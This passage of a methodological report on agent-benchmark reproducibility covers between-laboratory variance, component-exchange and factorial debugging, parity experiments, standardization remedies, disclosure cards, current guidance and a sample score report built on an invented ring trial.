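The memory kills don't prove that memory caused the failures, because the agent might have failed those attempts anyway. To test this, laboratory 6 has to change the memory limit and nothing else. When the logs give no such lead, a laboratory can start with the exchanges that cost least and change least:

| Component | How to exchange it |
|---|---|
| Grader | Grade the saved files again with the other laboratory's grader |
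| Sandbox | Run the scripted agent, then the real one, with the other laboratory's images and resource settings |
| Provider | Send the model's requests through the other laboratory's provider |
| Limits | Copy the time, turn and token limits |
| Prompt | Copy the instructions but keep the tools and the loop |
| Scaffold | Run the other laboratory's complete scaffold |

Shi and colleagues found that SWE-bench Pro's grader rejects reference solutions that don't end with a newline. Two scaffolds could therefore get different results for the same repair if only one saves it with a final newline.

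The laboratory should also rerun the tasks with its old setting. It chose these tasks because they had gone badly, so some might go better in a rerun even with nothing changed.

In the example, laboratory 6 runs the eight tasks five times under its old memory limit and five times under the limit that the other laboratories used. All 40 attempts fail under the old limit, and all 40 pass under the other. Five new runs of the full list then give a mean of 60.8%, and the eight tasks account for the whole rise of 8 points. Laboratory 6 adopts the others' limit instead of removing its own because Anthropic found that very generous memory makes some tasks easier.

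The coordinator can now repeat the precision calculation. The variance of the six means falls from 22.0 to 7.0. If the repeatability variance is still 9.0, the noise in a mean of five runs still accounts for 1.8 of that. This leaves a between-laboratory variance of 5.2:

| Quantity | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 6's mean | 52.8% | 60.8% |
| Between-laboratory standard deviation | 4.5 | 2.3 |
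| Reproducibility standard deviation | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Limit for two runs in different laboratories | 15.1 | 10.5 |

The memory limit caused about three quarters of the between-laboratory variance. The remaining spread is larger than run-to-run noise would usually produce. With six laboratories, the 95% interval for σ_L is about 1.0 to 6.3 points.

The results should include both estimates. The estimate of 4.5 describes how closely the laboratories agreed under the instructions they received, and the estimate of 2.3 describes how closely they might agree if the instructions fixed the memory limit. The 2.3 may be too low, because the staff looked for a fault only in the laboratory with the lowest score. A fault can also move a score towards the average, so the coordinator should search all six laboratories' logs for processes killed for exceeding the memory limit.

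### Causes that act together

Exchanging one component at a time can miss a cause that depends on another. Suppose the eight tasks had needed both more memory and more time than laboratory 6 allowed:

| | Old time limit | Longer time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old memory limit | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Higher memory limit | 52.8% | 60.8% |

If raising the memory and time limits together adds 8 points to a score but raising either alone has no effect, staff who test one change at a time might wrongly rule out both. A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination. The interaction is the effect of more memory under the longer time limit minus its effect under the old one, which here is 8 − 0 = 8 points.

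With five runs per combination and a σ_r of 3 points, the estimated interaction has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The estimated average effect of each limit has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, because the factorial design uses all 20 runs to estimate each effect. A simple comparison of five runs with five would have a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

Zhang and colleagues found such an interaction when they tested seven models on ComtradeBench with two scaffolds and two scoring rules. The original scorer checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report, but not whether the records were true. It gave an empty file 0.648, and gave invented records the same 0.987 as correct ones. Improving only the scorer left the models tied, because the original scaffold did most of the task for them. Changing only the scaffold was not enough either, because the original scorer hid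 much of the difference between the models. Their scores separated clearly only after both changes.

A full factorial design needs eight combinations for three components and 64 for six, so it is practical only for a few suspected components. It takes fewer runs to install the other laboratory's complete setup, confirm that the gap closes, and then restore the original components one by one. In the example with two limits, restoring either old limit would bring the gap back, so the staff would find both causes.

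### Parity experiments

People who move a benchmark to a new harness can look for disagreements before anyone relies on the new scores. In a parity experiment, they run the same agent and model in the original software and in the new harness, with identical prompts, tools and settings. Shi and colleagues did this when they moved more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor, with three runs on each side by default.

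Harbor first requires the benchmark's reference solutions to pass in the new harness. Contributors then test five to ten tasks in both the original harness and the new one, do one full run in each and, if all looks well, bring the total to three in each. This order keeps them from paying for three full runs in one harness before they find a fault in the other.

The two sides match if the ranges of their scores overlap. In the guide's example, the original software scores 44.0, 45.5 and 46.1, and Harbor scores 43.8, 45.0 and 45.6, so they match. The rule is easy to apply, but with three runs each, two identical setups would fail it 10% of the time. If σ_r is 3 points, the rule would detect a true 5-point difference only about half the time. More runs make the rule less likely to detect a real difference, because the ranges widen. With ten runs each, it would detect the same 5-point difference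 about 4% of the time, while an ordinary comparison of the two means would detect it about 96% of the time. Shi and colleagues describe a better criterion, which compares the means and takes their standard errors into account.

A comparison on Harbor's page for SWE-bench Verified shows how the two criteria can disagree. A leaderboard run of GPT-5 mini with the mini-swe-agent scaffold scored 56.3%, and three Harbor runs averaged 54.5%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. The comparison covers 499 tasks and leaves out one that needs more resources than Harbor's usual sandbox service provides.

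That standard error is too small for any Harbor run to have reached 56.3%, so the ranges do not overlap. But the leaderboard has only one run, so even identical setups would fail the overlap rule half the time. The standard error implies a σ_r of about 1.2 points, which gives the 1.8-point gap a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The result is therefore compatible with both no real difference and a difference of 4 points.

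Very small parity sets provide even less information. In *RExBench*, Edwards reports three runs of each of two research tasks. Harbor scored 100% on both tasks, while the original scored 100% on one and 66.67% on the other because one attempt failed.

Parity with one agent also doesn't guarantee that every task works with another. Harbor's version of GAIA2, a test of assistants in simulated apps, had a parity experiment with the benchmark's own agent on 100 of its 800 scenarios. Shi and colleagues later reviewed four GAIA2 tasks that other agents had rarely solved. They found that Harbor's version never triggered the events the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did.

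## Reducing the differences and reporting what remains

Laboratories can prevent many disagreements by agreeing on parts of the setup before anyone runs a test. The table orders the remedies by the largest gap each might have closed in the comparisons described so far:

| Remedy | Example of a gap it addresses |
|---|---|
| Same scaffold | 36 to 80 points for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Same provider and model version | About 40 points for GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond |
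| Same sandbox image and network rules | 21 points for Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Pro |
| Same task version and grader | 12 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2 |
| Same memory limits | 6 points for a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| More runs | 2 to 6 points between the best and worst of ten runs on SWE-bench Verified |

These are extreme cases, so the order suggests where to look first but can't predict how much a remedy will achieve.

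### What each remedy fixes

A shared harness applies several of these remedies because it starts the same sandboxes, enforces the same limits and calls the same graders. It does not necessarily standardize the scaffold. Zhu and colleagues point out that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) offers a common scaffold built on smolagents, while Harbor lets each agent keep its own. If one laboratory runs Claude Code in Harbor and another runs OpenHands, they are still testing two systems. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering tools to a model, standardizes even less, since each scaffold still has its own prompts, memory and parser.

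Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, supplies standard code for querying models, handling errors and logging results. Government institutes recommend such software in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026), partly because laboratories make mistakes when they write this code themselves. The evidence that such software brings scores closer together is indirect. The institutes' GSM8K scores converged once the institutes had compared code and settings, but that test involved no tools.

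Using the same provider matters for closed models too, because more than one company may offer the same model. Zhu and colleagues note that the content policy of Microsoft's Azure service may lead it to reject a prompt that OpenAI's own service accepts. Laboratories should therefore agree on a provider and a dated model version.

Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark authors to release a fixed version of the sandbox environment and a procedure that resets it to the same state. They describe three web searches that ended in wrong answers because of an outdated search snippet, a website that refused access and a search index that had changed. A frozen copy of the web prevents such failures but makes the test less realistic. Zhu and colleagues accept this and compare an evaluation to a written exam, which can't cover every situation at work but gives comparable results for all candidates. Laboratories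 also need a common rule for what agents may do with the access they have, and NIST suggests standardizing these permissions for each benchmark.

Sharing an image does not standardize memory limits, because each laboratory's machines enforce them. Laboratories need to agree on both the guaranteed allocation and the kill threshold.

Common graders need exact version numbers. The network recommends a scheme in which the first number changes after a significant redesign, the second after additions or adjustments, and the third after bug fixes. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 repairs were largely bug fixes, yet they raised one system's score by 12 points, so it is safer to compare scores only when the full version numbers match.

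Repeated runs come last because they reduce only σ_r. But a laboratory can add runs without anyone's cooperation, and it needs them to tell whether any of the other remedies worked.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Standardizing can bring scores closer together while moving all of them further from the truth. If laboratories' scores are on average *b* points away from the value they want to measure, the typical error of one laboratory's score, ignoring run-to-run noise, is

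√(b² + σ_L²)

Suppose that laboratories using their own scaffolds score a model 2 points too low on average, with a σ_L of 4.5. The typical error is 4.9 points. They then adopt a locked package that cuts σ_L to 1.5 but handles long histories poorly, so they now score the model 6 points too low on average. Their scores agree three times as closely, but the typical error has risen to 6.2 points.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how large a shared bias could be. If ten laboratories had tested GPT-6 Astra with the Standard setup, their scores would probably have agreed closely, and none would have discovered how much better the model does when the scaffold keeps its reasoning.

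Debugging can also create a shared bias. The network advises evaluators to check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate substantial discrepancies. This is a good way to find a badly configured model. But if laboratories stop looking for faults once their scores match the developer's, the remaining faults will tend to be ones that bring their scores closer to the developer's. A laboratory can limit this bias by recording its first score before debugging and by reading logs even from runs whose scores matched.

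### One scaffold, several scaffolds or free elicitation

| Approach | Agreement between laboratories | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One locked scaffold | Probably highest | Every laboratory shares the scaffold's faults | Comparing models under stated conditions |
| Several shared scaffolds, reported side by side | High within each scaffold | More setup work | Ranking models across scaffolds |
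| Free elicitation with full disclosure | Probably lowest | Scores depend on skill and effort | Finding out how much a model can do |

For the second approach, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds, with the same tasks, environment and stopping rules. Laboratories would report how much scores vary across scaffolds and across models, and how often the models swap ranks. Results from two scaffolds are weak evidence about other scaffolds. In the earlier reliability example, six scaffolds did much better than two for the same number of trials.

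Free elicitation needs separate tasks for tuning and for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using a handful of tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. This leaves very few scored tasks in agent benchmarks. On the invented list of 100 tasks, σ_r would double from 3 to 6 points if the laboratory scored only 25 of them. If each laboratory drew its own 25, their scores would also come from different tasks, so a coordinator should set the same split for everyone.

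A regulator interested in dangerous capabilities has reason to ask for two scores, one from a locked scaffold and the highest from free elicitation. The first makes models easier to compare, and a large gap between the two suggests that the locked scaffold is limiting the model's performance. ARC Prize already does something similar by labelling which of its two setups produced each score.

### What current guidance asks for

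NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2, the US guidance that covers agents, by early December 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The practices are voluntary and cover setting objectives, running evaluations and reporting results for language models and agent systems.

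In their comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University describe several practices that would help laboratories compare agent scores. Evaluators should document their settings, consider publishing results for individual tasks and qualify their claims. NIST lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. But it treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers want it to be a requirement.

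The statistical advice in NIST's draft covers two sources of variation, the randomness of the model's replies and the choice of tasks. NIST also warns that prompts and environments can cause variation that the analysis leaves out. An evaluator could therefore publish a correctly calculated confidence interval that doesn't account for variation between laboratories (σ_L).

The network's document gives detailed advice on automated evaluations but excludes agent evaluations. It recommends keeping full logs and recording the model version, provider, code version and all relevant settings. Many of these practices also apply to agents. For scaffold design, sandbox configuration and agent reliability, the network refers readers to other sources, including NIST's unfinished draft. The document also does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for deciding whether two scores differ.

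More guidance may follow. In Seoul in July, network members discussed open questions about evaluating agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The European Union's code of practice goes further in one respect. The network notes that an appendix to the code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In its brief summary, the network does not specify how closely repeated scores must agree, who must repeat the evaluation or which scaffold they must use. For agents, these details determine how demanding the requirement is. A developer that claims reproducibility should state whether a second laboratory repeated the evaluation, whether that laboratory used the same package or its own scaffold, and how closely the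 scores agreed.

### Disclosure proposals

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes attaching a "Harness Card" to every agent score. The card has seven parts, shown here with settings from the paper's "Full" scaffold:

| Part | What the card discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits | 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
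| Tool | Tools, their descriptions and error messages | Task-relevant tools, structured errors |
| Context | Size, compression, retrieval and lasting memory | 32,000 tokens, older steps summarized |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping rule, retries | Three attempts after a failed call |
| Observability | Logs and checkpoints | Full logs, last ten checkpoints |
| Verification | Parser, self-checks, final validation | Self-check at every step |
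| Governance | Permissions and human approval | List of permitted tools |

The card covers the scaffold well but has no explicit field for memory limits, the provider or the benchmark's grader. Two laboratories could fill in identical cards and still get scores that differ by several points. The card also has no field for reply length. In the paper's experiment, all three models had a limit of 4,096 output tokens, which the researchers disclosed in a separate list of model settings. That limit might have held back a model that reasons at length, and a reader with only the card would not know about it.

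The researchers also want reports to include a recovery rate, the share of detected errors from which the agent recovers within a given number of steps, but they did not calculate it for their own experiment. Recovery rates would be hard to compare between laboratories, because a scaffold that detects only obvious errors could have a higher rate than one that also detects subtle ones.

Other projects focus on making reports consistent. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes EveryEvalEver, a common reporting format with a public database of more than 22,000 results. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government proposes general principles for evaluators of all kinds but accepts that disclosure norms will vary. A common format helps only if laboratories fill it in, and the Evaluation Cards project found that they usually leave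 out the basic settings.

### Objections to disclosure

Developers compete partly through their scaffolds, so they may refuse to publish prompts or methods for managing context. They can still name the product, its exact version and the limits they used, which is enough to identify the system. An outside evaluator could inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer also runs the model in a public scaffold, readers can compare that score with others, but they couldn't trace a gap between it and the score from the developer's own scaffold to a particular prompt or tool.

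Disclosure also doesn't prevent a developer from trying many scaffolds and publishing only the one that makes its model look best, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* acknowledges. The network's advice to record discarded settings as well as final ones would help if the developer published at least the number of setups it tried.

Publishing logs can leak tasks and their solutions. NIST points out that solutions can contaminate an evaluation even if the benchmark is newer than the model. But the Princeton researchers consider transcripts essential for judging whether an agent acted safely. Laboratories can address both concerns by publishing settings and pass-or-fail results under coded task names, sharing full logs privately, and releasing those logs publicly when they retire the tasks.

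Disclosing the settings takes little work if the harness records them automatically. Running several scaffolds is more expensive, but the cost varies widely. The final runs of the three-by-three experiment in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cost $216 for 1,800 attempts. At HAL's average of $1.84 per attempt, the same design would cost about $3,300. A laboratory that can't afford to run several scaffolds can still disclose the one it used and limit its claims to that scaffold.

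### A model score report

The following report uses laboratory 1 from the invented ring trial, with invented settings. The estimate of σ_L was made after the coordinator fixed the memory limit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 61.0% of attempts passed; 100 tasks, none excluded; benchmark version 2.1.0 |
| Runs | Five complete runs, October 12–14, 2026: 61, 58, 64, 60 and 62% |
| Repeatability | σ_r = 3.0 points for one run; 1.3 points for the mean of five |
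| Reproducibility | σ_L = 2.3 points, from six laboratories with this setup (95% interval 1.0 to 6.3) |
| Model | Dated version, provider, reasoning effort and sampling settings |
| Scaffold | Name, version and checksum; two setups tried on separate tasks |
| Sandbox | Image checksum; 4 GB of memory guaranteed, 12 GB maximum; package registries only |
| Limits | Two hours and 5 million tokens per attempt; 4% of attempts reached a limit |
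| Grader | Version and checksum; crashes counted as failures (1% of attempts) |
| Claim | Performance of this model in this scaffold |

If nobody has run a ring trial, the laboratory should write "unknown" under reproducibility, or give an assumed value and explain where it comes from. An estimate from another benchmark or from laboratories that shared a scaffold may be much too low. If the field is left blank, readers may assume that σ_L is zero.

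### Reading a gap between two published scores

Suppose a second laboratory reports 67.0% for another model, also from five runs. A reader can judge the 6-point gap in three steps:

1. Check that both scores use the same tasks, version and scoring rule. If the scaffolds differ, the gap compares systems, and any claim about the models needs a σ_L that includes the effect of the scaffold.
2. Calculate the noise limit, 1.96 × √(σ_r²/K₁ + σ_r²/K₂), where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of runs. Run-to-run variation alone could explain a smaller gap.
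3. Calculate the full limit, 1.96 × √(2σ_L² + σ_r²/K₁ + σ_r²/K₂). Only a larger gap is good evidence of a difference between the models.

With a σ_r of 3 points for both models, the noise limit is 3.7 points. With a σ_L of 2.3 points, the full limit is 7.4 points. The 6-point gap lies between the two limits, so it is probably more than run-to-run noise, but differences between the laboratories could explain it. The full limit is uncertain, ranging from about 5 to 18 points across the 95% interval for σ_L.

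When σ_L is unknown, the reader can calculate how small it would have to be for the gap to be evidence of a difference between the models. Here that value is 1.7 points, so anyone who claims that the second model is better has to argue that σ_L is smaller. If one laboratory had tested both models in the same setup, much of its effect on the scores would cancel, and the noise limit would be a better guide.

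Many published scores come from a single run and give no σ_r. The binomial formula is then a cautious substitute, because it gives the largest possible σ_r if attempts are independent. For two scores near 60% on the same 500 tasks, the formula gives a noise limit of about 6 points, compared with 4.2 points using the typical σ_r of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, papers report gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances. Gains of that size between single runs on 500 tasks are within the noise limit, even before allowing for differences between laboratories.
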